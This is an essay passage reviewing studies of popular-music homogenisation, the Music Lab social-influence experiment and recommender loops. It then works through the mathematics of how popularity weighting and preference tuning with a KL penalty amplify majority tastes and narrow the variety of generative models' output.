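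Median loudness rose from −22 to −13 decibels, measured against the loudest signal a digital recording can hold. The spread between quieter and louder moments stayed at about 9.5 decibels, though recordings have little room left to get louder. The researchers conjecture that an old tune would pass for a new one if someone simplified its chord changes, replaced the instruments and turned up the volume.

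Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied 30-second clips of 17,094 songs, covering 86% of the Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010. They too used software to turn sound into code words, but then described each song as a mixture of sixteen topics, eight for harmony and eight for timbre. One harmonic topic consists of major chords without changes, and one timbral topic is loud, energetic guitar.

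Mauch and colleagues measured variety in four ways. They counted the different songs on the chart each year, calculated the effective number of styles and the effective number of topics (the same idea as the Vendi score), and measured disparity, which is how widely songs were scattered around the average. The number of topics and the disparity changed most, both falling to a low around 1986 and then rising to their highest levels in the early 2000s. The researchers found no steady homogenisation and little sign of a repeating cycle.

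Variety reached its low point in the early 1980s because of timbre, not harmony. Percussive drum sounds and loud guitars took over the chart as new wave, disco and hard rock flourished. Variety recovered when rap displaced these sounds. Lopes had counted new wave as a success for innovation. It did bring in many new artists, but by this measure it also made the charts sound more alike. A new style adds variety while it is one of many, but can reduce it once half the chart has adopted it.

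Despite their different conclusions, both audio studies found that timbre became less varied from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Their findings differ only after that, probably partly because of their samples. Mauch and colleagues studied only hits, and rap could dominate the charts without dominating a general collection of recordings.

They also measured different things. Serrà and colleagues pooled beats across songs, while disparity compares whole songs. If a chart changes from five songs for solo piano and five for solo guitar to ten songs that use both instruments equally, the total amount of each instrument stays the same. A pooled count would therefore show no change, though every song now has the same timbre. Conversely, rare sounds may vanish from the pool while songs begin to differ more in how they combine the remaining sounds, which would produce the disagreement after 1986.

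Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, used the Million Song Dataset but separated Hot 100 songs from random samples. By their measures, hits were no more alike in pitch or rhythm than fifty years before. They had become more alike in loudness, and similarity in timbre varied from era to era. So for pitch at least, the disagreement can't come from the source of the data and must come largely from the choice of songs and measures.

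Serrà and colleagues' finding on pitch also has some support. *On computational approaches to Pop music culture* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Georgieva, Ripollés and McFee (2024) confirmed the decline in pitch variety in 145,912 vocal tracks from 1955 to 2010. But they too used the Million Song Dataset, so their study does not test whether the result depends on which songs the dataset includes. The review adds that the dataset describes only limited aspects of the sound.

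### Slightly unusual hits

A chart can be varied even if each song on it succeeds by being ordinary, so it also matters which songs do best. Askin and Mauskapf (2017), in *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, collected the Hot 100 charts from 1958 to 2016 and obtained complete data on 25,102 songs. The Echo Nest, a music-data company that Spotify bought in 2014 for its recommendations, had scored each song on eleven features, including tempo, key, energy and danceability.

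They gave each song a typicality score by comparing its features with those of every song that had charted in the previous 52 weeks. They lowered the similarity of pairs from dissimilar genres, then averaged the results. The average song scored 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most songs were within about 0.06 of that, so by this measure hits resemble one another closely.

The most successful songs, however, were slightly less typical than average. Very unusual songs did worse and would have gained from being more ordinary, but most songs peaked lower and had shorter runs the more closely they resembled their neighbours. The Beatles' "Come Together", which reached number one in November 1969, scored 0.66. It was unusually low in energy and in what the company calls valence, or musical cheerfulness.

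The effects are small. A song with a typicality of 0.75 would be expected to last about 11.5 weeks on the chart, compared with 11 weeks for a song at the average of 0.81. In a separate analysis, a similar-sized increase in typicality went with an extra fall of just over 0.6 places a week. Askin and Mauskapf call that substantial, and it would add up to six or seven places over an eleven-week run, but it is less than a tenth of the seven places that songs move in an average week.

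The weekly result is more trustworthy than the size of the effect might suggest, because it compares each song with itself. A song can become more or less typical as other songs enter and leave the chart, while its artist, label and marketing budget stay largely the same, so these are unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison can't show why listeners tire of songs that resemble others on the chart, and the eleven features don't include lyrics.

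All these songs had already reached the Hot 100. Askin and Mauskapf also compared them with songs that never charted and found the charting songs slightly more typical. Parmer and Ahn similarly found that the complexity of hits clustered more tightly around the average than that of songs picked at random. Being fairly ordinary seems to help a song reach the chart, and being a little unusual seems to help it do well once it is there.

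This gives songwriters a reason to depart from last year's hits, but only slightly. If many of them move in the same direction, the sound of pop can change a good deal over a decade even though each song stays close to other hits of its time. Mauch and colleagues found something like this with the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. On two of the four main dimensions along which songs differed, the two groups were ahead of a trend that had begun before they arrived in America, and on the other two they sounded like everybody else.

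### Simpler tunes and slower charts

The recordings that Serrà, Mauch and their colleagues analysed end in 2010, before streaming became the usual way to hear music, and Askin and Mauskapf's songs end in early 2016. Hamilton and Pearce's *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts* (2024) covers melodies from the five biggest American songs of each year from 1950 to 2022. People transcribed the melodies of all 366 songs by hand because software still struggles to pick out a tune from a recording.

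The tunes became simpler and faster. Hamilton and Pearce tested for sudden changes and found them in 1975 and 2000, with a weaker one around 1996.

| Average melody | 1950–74 | 1975–99 | 2000–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes per second | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Notes per bar | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Step between notes, in semitones | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Range holding two-thirds of the notes, in semitones | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

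Pitch and rhythm also became easier to predict. Unlike the changes in timbre that Mauch and colleagues measured, these trends never reversed, and each break sped them up. This is some evidence for the complaint that tunes aren't what they used to be, at least for the biggest hits.

But simpler melodies aren't necessarily more alike. Hamilton and Pearce measured how complex each tune was, and didn't compare the tunes with each other. Part of the simplicity could also come from the speed, since singers who fit more notes into each second may need smaller steps between them. The researchers speculate that musicians have moved their effort from melody to timbre, because digital instruments offer far more sounds than a singer has notes. They also speculate that studio software encourages people to build songs from repeated loops. Their sample is small, at five songs a year.

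The timing makes it hard to blame streaming. The last break Hamilton and Pearce found was in 2000, when people still bought CDs, though tests of this kind have trouble detecting a change near the end of the data. Askin and Mauskapf's typicality scores were lower from the 1970s to the 1990s and also began to rise after 2000.

Turnover at the top of the chart has slowed as well. *Who remembers the Beatles?* reports fewer different number-one singles a year from the 1990s to 2015 than from the 1960s to the 1990s, and about as few as in the 1940s and 1950s. Part of this fall may come from a change in how songs were counted. In 1991 *Billboard* replaced sales and airplay reports from shops and stations with computerised data, and Askin and Mauskapf found that songs stayed on the chart longer afterwards. Peterson and Berger's measure of variety would therefore have fallen even if musicians and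 listeners had behaved the same as before.

De Laat (2014), in *Innovation and Diversity Redux*, separated novelty from variety in American recordings from 1990 to 2009. New artists introduced new musical forms, while performers who wrote and produced their own songs were more likely to add variety. In the years after the CD, specialist producers supplied most of the innovation, and de Laat describes the resulting music as "devoid of diversity". A small group of producers can keep changing the sound of pop while keeping songs similar to one another.

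### Steady habits and sudden breaks

In some ways, the charts have been as conservative as Frith said. Major chords without changes were the most common harmonic topic in 43 of the 50 years that Mauch and colleagues studied, even as soul, disco, punk and synthesisers arrived. But the dominant-seventh chords of jazz and blues became about 75% rarer between 1960 and 2009, gradually and with no obvious turning point.

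Mauch and colleagues also found that the chart changed abruptly around 1964, 1983 and 1991. They divided the fifty years into three-month periods, measured how much the songs in each period differed from those in every other, and looked for dates when the songs before and after differed most. Music changed four to six times as fast at the peak of these breaks as in the lulls that followed. In 1964 soul and rock gained a larger share of the chart while doo-wop's share shrank. The largest break was in 1991, when rap's share grew and rock's shrank.

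Kim and Askin offer one explanation of when musical innovation is more likely. Using the same eleven features as Askin and Mauskapf, along with the lyrics, they measured how alike the songs on the Hot 100 were in sound and in words. New genres, or new combinations of genres, were more likely about a year after the songs had been alike in sound but varied in words, or the reverse. They suggest that similarity gives musicians something to react against, while variety shows them that listeners will accept something different. When songs are alike in both respects, doing something different looks too risky, and when they are varied in both, it is hard to stand out. The pattern is statistically strong, but the data contain only fourteen broad genres, so most of the innovations they counted are probably combinations rather than new genres.

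Charts are also slow to show where new music comes from. The music historian John Covach objected that Mauch and colleagues missed important moments in pop that never reached the singles charts, and their own account of rap illustrates the point. They trace it to the South Bronx of the 1970s, where it developed in partial isolation from the mainstream. It remained very rare on the Hot 100 until the mid-1980s, then became the chart's largest single style. The music that did most to restore variety to the charts after 1986 came from people who weren't writing for a general audience, and a sample of popular songs would have included almost none of it for about a decade.

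## The Music Lab experiment

A chart records only one course of events, so it doesn't show how much of a number one song's success came from the song itself and how much from other people having already bought it. This matters when training a model on popular examples, as Meta did when it used likes to help choose pictures for Emu. If people tend to like what others have already liked, a count of likes measures something besides taste. To measure this effect, researchers would have to release the same songs several times to similar audiences and see whether the same ones became hits.

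### Eight copies of one market

In 2004 Salganik, Dodds and Watts, three researchers at Columbia University, ran a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by little-known bands. They describe it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They drew the bands at random from a music-hosting site and dropped any that had toured widely or attracted many visitors. They then showed the list to a student-radio DJ and a music editor, neither of whom recognised any of the bands or songs.

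Over five months 14,341 people took part, most recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants saw a menu of band names and song titles. When they clicked on a title, the song played. They rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. They could try as many songs as they liked. On average they tried between three and four, though at least half tried no more than one.

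The site randomly assigned participants to nine groups. The independent group saw only the names. The other eight groups, which the researchers call worlds, also saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and participants could not see the counts from other worlds.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the grid version, the songs appeared in three columns, and the site shuffled their order for each person. In the ranked version, they appeared in a single column, and people in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

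The counts affected what people tried. In the grid version, people who could see the counts had about a 20% chance of trying whichever song was in first place and a 7% chance of trying an average one, according to *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). In the ranked version, the chances were almost 50% for the first-place song and about 5% for an average one.

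### Bigger hits that were harder to predict

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. To measure unpredictability, they took the gap between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another, then averaged these gaps over all songs and pairs of worlds. For the independent group, they compared random halves of the group. The gaps in the table come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). The average song had 2.1% of the downloads.

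| | Grid version | Ranked version |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Average gap, halves of the independent group | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Average gap, pairs of worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

Every world was more unequal than the independent group, and every world in the ranked version was more unequal than any in the grid version. The worlds also differed from one another by more than chance would explain. The increase in unpredictability from the grid version to the ranked version is less certain because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

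The songs that the independent group liked best still rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. In The New York Times, Watts gives the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had only a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world.

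Salganik and Watts also asked how much a record executive could learn in advance. They started with an executive who guesses that all 48 songs will have equal shares. Knowing the independent group's downloads would reduce the error of that guess by only 16% in a world of the ranked version. In their third experiment, which had 2,930 older and more international participants who each tried twice as many songs, the reduction was 38%. Downloads from a world in one of these two experiments were almost useless for predicting the other, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other.

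These results count against the reply Adorno could have made to Frith, that records built from the same parts succeed or fail by luck. The songs' average ranks in the grid and ranked versions had a correlation of 0.93, so listeners did not treat the songs as interchangeable. Taste also varied by audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, was in the bottom half of the ranking in six of the eight ranked worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of older listeners.

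Luck still mattered a good deal for moderately appealing songs, which may help explain why the record companies Frith describes waited for a record to start selling before they spent heavily on it. They didn't need to know whether the early sales came from the song or from luck, because their spending would increase the record's lead either way.

### How long early luck lasts

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts describe a harsher test with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they inverted the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest download count and the least popular appeared first with the highest. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

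The sociologist van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same data, that false popularity can help a poor song without keeping it ahead of a good one. He judged the songs by the independent group's downloads and looked at the 20 pairs in which the swap had put the worse song ahead. In every pair, the better song then gained on the worse one. In one world, the best song was at the bottom of a long list, but among the later half of participants it still had 99 downloads to the worst song's 58.

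Van de Rijt's explanation is that a worse song can stay ahead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would naturally prefer the worse of two songs, but by accident 95% of the first listeners choose it. If later listeners give equal weight to their own taste and to the song's share of past choices, 55% of them will choose it. The next group sees a share of about 75% and chooses the song 45% of the time, and the lead eventually disappears.

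He also split the downloads in each of the original sixteen worlds into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half's ranking with the independent group's. The later half was closer in fifteen worlds. In the grid version, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69 for the earlier half and between 0.73 and 0.81 for the later half, which is about as high as independent choices would have produced.

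This is good evidence that the order of songs tends to recover, but weaker evidence about their shares, which matter more for training because developers may weight examples by raw counts. Krumme and colleagues built a simulation that closely reproduced the original results, then extended the ranked version from about 2,500 plays to 100,000. The gap between worlds fell by only about a third, while the gap between independent groups fell by about 99%. The Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. So the songs may end up in roughly the right order while the leaders' advantage remains much too large.

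Van de Rijt's rule also assumes that people can easily find the less popular song. He says the rule may fail where shelf space or media attention is limited, as it was for the records that radio stations didn't play.

### What a model learns from a count

Two songs that people like equally can end up with very different download counts. In one world, the first few visitors might happen to choose song A, which ends with 900 downloads to song B's 300. In another, the first visitors might choose B, and the totals are reversed. A developer who has only the first world's counts, and who trains a model on each song in proportion to its downloads, will show the model A three times as often as B. The model will then learn more from A's chords and drum sounds, even though people like B just as much. Adding the two worlds together would give each song 1,200 downloads, but a real market produces only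 one set of counts.

Collecting more of the same data may not solve this problem. When people choose independently, a larger sample gives a more accurate measure of their taste. But when they can see the download counts, later choices partly repeat earlier ones, so a million downloads may reflect far fewer than a million separate judgements.

Krumme and colleagues found that the download counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Downloads per listen is therefore a better measure of taste than total downloads, at least among strangers on a website, since a friend's recommendation might also influence whether someone keeps a song.

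The errors in popularity-weighted training therefore depend on where the data come from. Likes and plays come from people who can often see what others chose, or whose options depend on it. The raters who compare two replies for preference tuning usually see only the replies, much like the independent group. Their pooled choices may still override minority tastes, but they shouldn't contain much of the luck that comes from early choices influencing later ones.

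### Recommenders that learn from plays

Music Lab's ranked version ordered its menu of songs by number of downloads. Streaming services do something similar for each listener, using a recommender, a program that predicts what a person will play and shows it to them. What listeners play then becomes data for the recommender's next round of training.

*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes this process on the homepage of YouTube Music. The ranking model trains continuously on the last four weeks of data on what the homepage displayed and what people played. Familiar songs get played, so the model ranks them higher, and they get played again. A new release has no such history, so the model tends to rank it low even when the listener already follows the artist.

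The team tested six ways to help new or unfamiliar music, and one combination. Each test ran for two weeks on millions of daily visitors, and the team compared them with visitors to the unchanged page. Raising the scores of recent releases just before the page appeared did little, because the learning loop cancelled the effect. Another change estimated how much of a song's success came from its position on the page and removed that part from the prediction. This made popular items less dominant and the selection more diverse, but did not lead people to more music that was new to them. New releases gained most when the model estimated its own uncertainty and favoured songs it had little data on, with some loss of engagement or diversity.

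These tests show that the loop can undo a deliberate push in the other direction. They don't show how varied people's listening would have been with no recommender. Ranganathan and colleagues cite work on Spotify by Anderson and others, which found that people's listening was consistently less diverse through the recommender than when they chose the music themselves. People whose listening became more diverse also moved away from the recommender. But people may choose recommendations when they want something familiar in the background, so the difference could come partly from their mood.

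Simulations can vary the recommender's influence while keeping the listeners' tastes the same. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the listening histories of 366 people on the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists, and a set of Amazon purchases. At each step, a simulated person either picks something from the recommended list or chooses without it. The researchers set how often people follow the recommender and periodically retrain it on the resulting choices.

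At the end of the simulations, people who followed the recommender more often sometimes had more varied histories. But when the researchers kept that rate fixed and tracked people over time, each person's variety fell under every recommender they tried, though the rate affected the level it fell from. Part of the fall may come from how the researchers modelled independent choice. Of the items a simulated person considers when choosing alone, 40% are popular with everyone and 40% are that person's own past favourites, so some repetition would occur even without recommendations.

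### How recommendations can widen listening

Barlacchi and colleagues also cite earlier work, including online experiments, in which recommendations led individuals to explore more widely while total demand became more concentrated. The two effects can easily occur together. Suppose ten listeners each play only one artist, and each has a different one. A recommender then introduces them all to the same two stars, and each listener splits their plays equally among the three artists. Each person now hears three artists instead of one, but the two stars together get two-thirds of all plays. The effective number of artists, calculated the same way as the Vendi score, falls from 10 to about 6.5.

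Ranganathan and colleagues cite research which found that people often enter an unfamiliar genre through its best-known, most accessible tracks and later move on to more specialised ones. A recommender that removed hits to increase variety might make new genres harder to enter.

### A recommender tuned on preferences

A small study of music for health suggests that the method of tuning matters as well as the data. In *Affective Music Recommendation*, Chan, Bannister and colleagues (2026) worked with LUCID, a company whose apps play music to people with dementia and to others who want to relax, concentrate or sleep. Its records covered 939 users and a catalogue of 6,988 songs. Experimenting on the moods of people who may be unable to skip a song would be unethical, so the team trained a model on these records to simulate a listener. It predicted how much of a song the person would play, whether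 they would like it, and how good and how energised they would feel.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing songs. The greedy policy always chose the song with the best predicted response. A second policy imitated the company's existing recommender. For the third, they started with that imitation and tuned it on pairs of songs where the simulated listener responded better to one than the other, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The fourth chose at random.

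| | Share of catalogue used | Predicted pleasantness (0–1) | Predicted share of each song played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.2% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Preference-tuned | 2.2% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Imitation | 2.9% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Random | 28.7% | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The greedy policy chose only about 14 different songs in the whole test. The preference-tuned policy chose about 150, a quarter fewer than the imitation policy it started from, but spread its choices more evenly. Even the random policy reached less than a third of the catalogue, because the test included only about 2,350 choices.

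The tuned policy probably avoided collapse mainly because the penalty kept it close to a recommender that already used a wider range of songs, though this lowered its predicted pleasure somewhat. The greedy policy had no such penalty. Its listeners were predicted to play less of each song than random listeners would, though they were supposed to enjoy it most.

The same simulated listener supplied the preferences and graded the results, so Chan and colleagues warn that the gains in mood may partly reflect flaws in the simulation. The policies were also optimized for predicted mood rather than plays, so the study can't show what tuning on popularity would do to a streaming service. A related risk arises when a generative model trains repeatedly on its own most popular outputs, but there is no fixed catalogue a developer could use to count the missing songs.

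## How training on popularity changes what a model produces

Chan and colleagues kept their music recommender varied mainly by penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. Developers use the same kind of penalty when they tune generative models on preferences. The strength of the penalty largely determines whether a style that 60% of people prefer makes up 60% of a model's output or nearly all of it.

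### From shares of plays to shares of output

Suppose a developer trains a model on songs in two styles, A and B, and counts each song in proportion to its plays. Training makes a model reproduce the mix of examples it receives, so the share of its output that goes to a song $x$ is

$$p(x) \propto w(x)\,p_0(x).$$

Here $p_0(x)$ is the share the song would have without weighting, $w(x)$ is its popularity weight, and $\propto$ means "in proportion to". If styles A and B each have half the songs, and A songs average three plays for every two of B songs, the model will produce A 60% of the time. It copies the shares of plays, including any part due to early luck. If a developer drops every song below a certain number of plays, those songs get a weight of zero, and a style with no songs above the cutoff disappears from the training data.

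Preference tuning takes two steps. The developer first fits a reward model's scores to the raters' choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into scores. If $r$ is the score, the chance that a rater picks A over B is

$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. If 60% of raters pick A, the odds are 3 to 2 and the gap is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.405.

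An algorithm then looks for the mix of outputs with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another, multiplied by a number $\beta$ that the developer chooses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the solution:

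$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty and therefore strong tuning. In the example, dividing the score gap by $\beta$ raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$. If the starting model produces the two styles equally often, the results are as follows.

| $\beta$ | Odds of A to B | Share of output in style A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
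| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

The bottom row shows majority amplification, in which a taste held by a modest majority supplies nearly all of a model's output. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, a style that 80% of people prefer would supply all but about one in a million answers. At 0.01, even a style that 51% prefer would supply about 98%.

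These figures describe a model whose tuning has run to completion. Developers often stop earlier, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If everyone thinks A is the better recording but 40% choose B by mistake, A should get nearly all the output, and strong tuning achieves this by working like a majority vote. If 40% prefer B, the same tuning discards their preference. Both cases produce the same 60/40 split, so a developer can't tell them apart from the pooled choices alone.

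### When one style starts ahead

Starting models rarely produce two styles equally often. In the next table, 60% of raters still prefer A, but how often the starting model produces A varies.

| Starting share of A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 56% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 5% | 37% |

With weak tuning, the model's output stays close to the starting model's, so a style most raters prefer can remain rare. With strong tuning, the style most raters prefer becomes dominant, unless it was very rare to begin with. If A starts at 20%, the two styles become equally common at a $\beta$ of about 0.29, and A reaches 60% at a $\beta$ of about 0.23. But the $\beta$ needed to reach 60% depends on the starting shares, which differ from request to request, while a developer normally sets one $\beta$ for all requests.

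The imbalance can be extreme for whole texts. A model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two language models and found that the starting model usually gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even.

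If raters like two styles equally, the score gap is zero and tuning doesn't change their starting shares, whatever the value of $\beta$. So preference tuning doesn't increase the share of a style that the model seldom produces, even if people would enjoy it as much as the styles the model produces often.

The reward model also scores each output separately, so the hundredth copy of a song scores as well as the first. Askin and Mauskapf found that songs lasted slightly longer on the chart when they differed a little from the other hits, but the standard formula includes no reward for that difference.

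### What pooling loses

The 60% may combine groups with different tastes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 20 points. Mentioning the grant then adds 3.2 points per student on average. But the comparisons show only that 80% prefer not to see it, so the reward model gives a lower score to answers that mention it. By the earlier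 arithmetic, with equal starting shares and $\beta = 0.1$, the chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

They also show that if raters compare every possible pair equally often, pooling ranks outputs by the Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by the share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose 55% of raters rank three styles in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B. But B beats C every time and beats A 45% of the time, so it wins about 73% of its comparisons, while A wins 55%. The reward model scores B highest because nobody ranks it last. Frith's maxim for radio, that the secret of success was to offend nobody, describes this outcome well. Pooling can therefore override a majority as well as a minority, depending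 on which outputs the raters happened to compare.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of pooling two simulated groups' preferences about film reviews. The larger group wanted positive reviews and was indifferent to length, while the smaller group wanted short reviews and was indifferent to tone. A short, positive review would have satisfied both, but the model tuned on the pooled preferences wrote very positive text that did not reflect the smaller group's preference for short reviews.

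Averaging alone probably can't explain this result. If most raters choose between long and short at random and the rest always choose short, the pooled choices lean towards short, and strong tuning should amplify that. The reward model may have failed to learn the weaker signal, or tuning may have stopped too soon to amplify it. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model can't fully match the tastes of any group that is distinctive enough, and that the smallest possible mismatch grows as the group's share of the raters shrinks.

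Their remedy is to sort raters into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each group, and tune the main model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. This protects the students who need the grant, but it also gives much power to any group that is hard to please. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

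### Disagreement over the cause

Researchers disagree about why tuned models settle on so few answers. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the cause is the usual training objective, whose best solution often contains little variety even with unlimited computing power and perfect data. They calculate that with $\beta$ at 0.001, which they describe as common, a score difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another.

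*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. The two results are consistent, since an answer with one chance in $10^{43}$ still has a probability above zero, though nobody will ever see it. For listeners, it matters whether a style turns up often enough to hear.

Another explanation concerns the direction of the penalty. The KL divergence isn't symmetrical, and most developers use the reverse KL, which penalizes a model heavily for producing things the target lacks but only lightly for leaving out things the target contains. A model that cannot match a target with two peaks therefore tends to cover only one. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a paper on training models to reason, attributes the loss of variety to this tendency. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible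 enough model can match both peaks under either version of the KL, so the target's shape matters more.

That reply depends on how flexible real models are. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model cannot represent the ideal target, which is to give only valid answers in their original proportions. When $\beta$ is small, training then favours any small gain in valid answers, however much variety the model loses. If this is right, a better target would help but would not be enough.

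One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the training process matters too. They trained a language model to answer 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. The formula predicts that the odds between the two answers will not change, but all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain the runs that settled on 1, but not the few that settled on 2. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one explanation, that small leads grow during training because each answer's reward counts in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer.

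The proposed corrections also differ in what they would have a model produce. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that if 60% of raters prefer A, the model produces A 60% of the time, however often it did so before. Applied directly, this term made a small model write gibberish, because most possible strings of words are nonsense that the reward model never learned to score. Their working version applies the term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch between the models' preferences and the reward model's by 29% in one model and 41% in another.

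GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the scores of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, until all answers above a chosen quality threshold are equally likely. If both styles pass the threshold, each makes up half the output, even though 60% of raters prefer A. In their test on open-ended requests, the correction increased the number of distinct answers, but the answers were still closer in meaning to one another than the untuned model's were.

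Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that preserves variety. Some settings can also reproduce the proportions of raters' preferences, but quality fell as variety increased, so they got the best results from a setting between those and ordinary tuning.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, has no built-in preference for the majority. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by how often two answers to the same question match. In the two-style example, the chance of a match is 52% when the shares are 60/40 and about 97% when they are 98/2. The model's match rate divided by the rate for people is above 1 if the model is too uniform and below 1 if it is too varied.

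In one experiment, four small language models were fine-tuned on real people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people in the same demographic group did. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human rate on every survey. In a second test, on human-written computer programs, two models started out more varied than people and two less varied, and all four moved closer to the human level.

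Small datasets were less reliable. The model that began closest to human variety became more uniform, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, before it recovered. This may help explain why Fortier and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on only about a thousand examples, still compared time to a river in nearly half its attempts. The surveys also recorded many people's answers to the same question, each chosen from a short list, so the data directly contained the spread of opinion, unlike a collection with one story or song per request.

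Fine-tuning can therefore correct a model's variety, but only to the level of its examples. A model fine-tuned successfully on hit records would match the range of the hits but miss music that never charted. Skobelev and colleagues treat this as separate from the collapse in variety caused by the goal of preference tuning, which more preference data would not fix.

### Training on the model's own outputs

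Popularity weighting can become as strong as preference tuning if developers repeat it. For example, the pictures that Midjourney's users pick may enter the next model's training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that when users choose from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies a picture's share by $e^{r(x)}$, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as preference tuning with $\beta = 1/t$. In the two-style example, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, so ten rounds give A 98%, the same as tuning once with $\beta = 0.1$.

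Offering fewer candidates slows this down, because users often have to choose between outputs in the same style. With two candidates at a time, A's share rises from 50% to 55% in the first round and reaches 89% after ten.

Keeping some original data in every training round prevents B from disappearing, though A still gains share. If half the training data always comes from the original 50/50 mix and users choose from many candidates, A's share settles at about 59%. If only a tenth does, it settles at about 87%.

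These calculations assume that tastes stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. With no outside data, any style can become permanently dominant if it starts far enough ahead, because its lead also shifts users' tastes towards it. With enough outside data, the model and its users settle into the same stable mix wherever they began.

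In the Music Lab experiment, van de Rijt found that better songs recovered from a bad start because later listeners still had their own taste. In Wei and colleagues' model, that taste disappears too. But their proof of lock-in covers only a style that already supplies most of the output and closely suits its users, and they assume how fast tastes drift. They cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions. These experiments make some drift plausible but don't show that people would lose their own taste.

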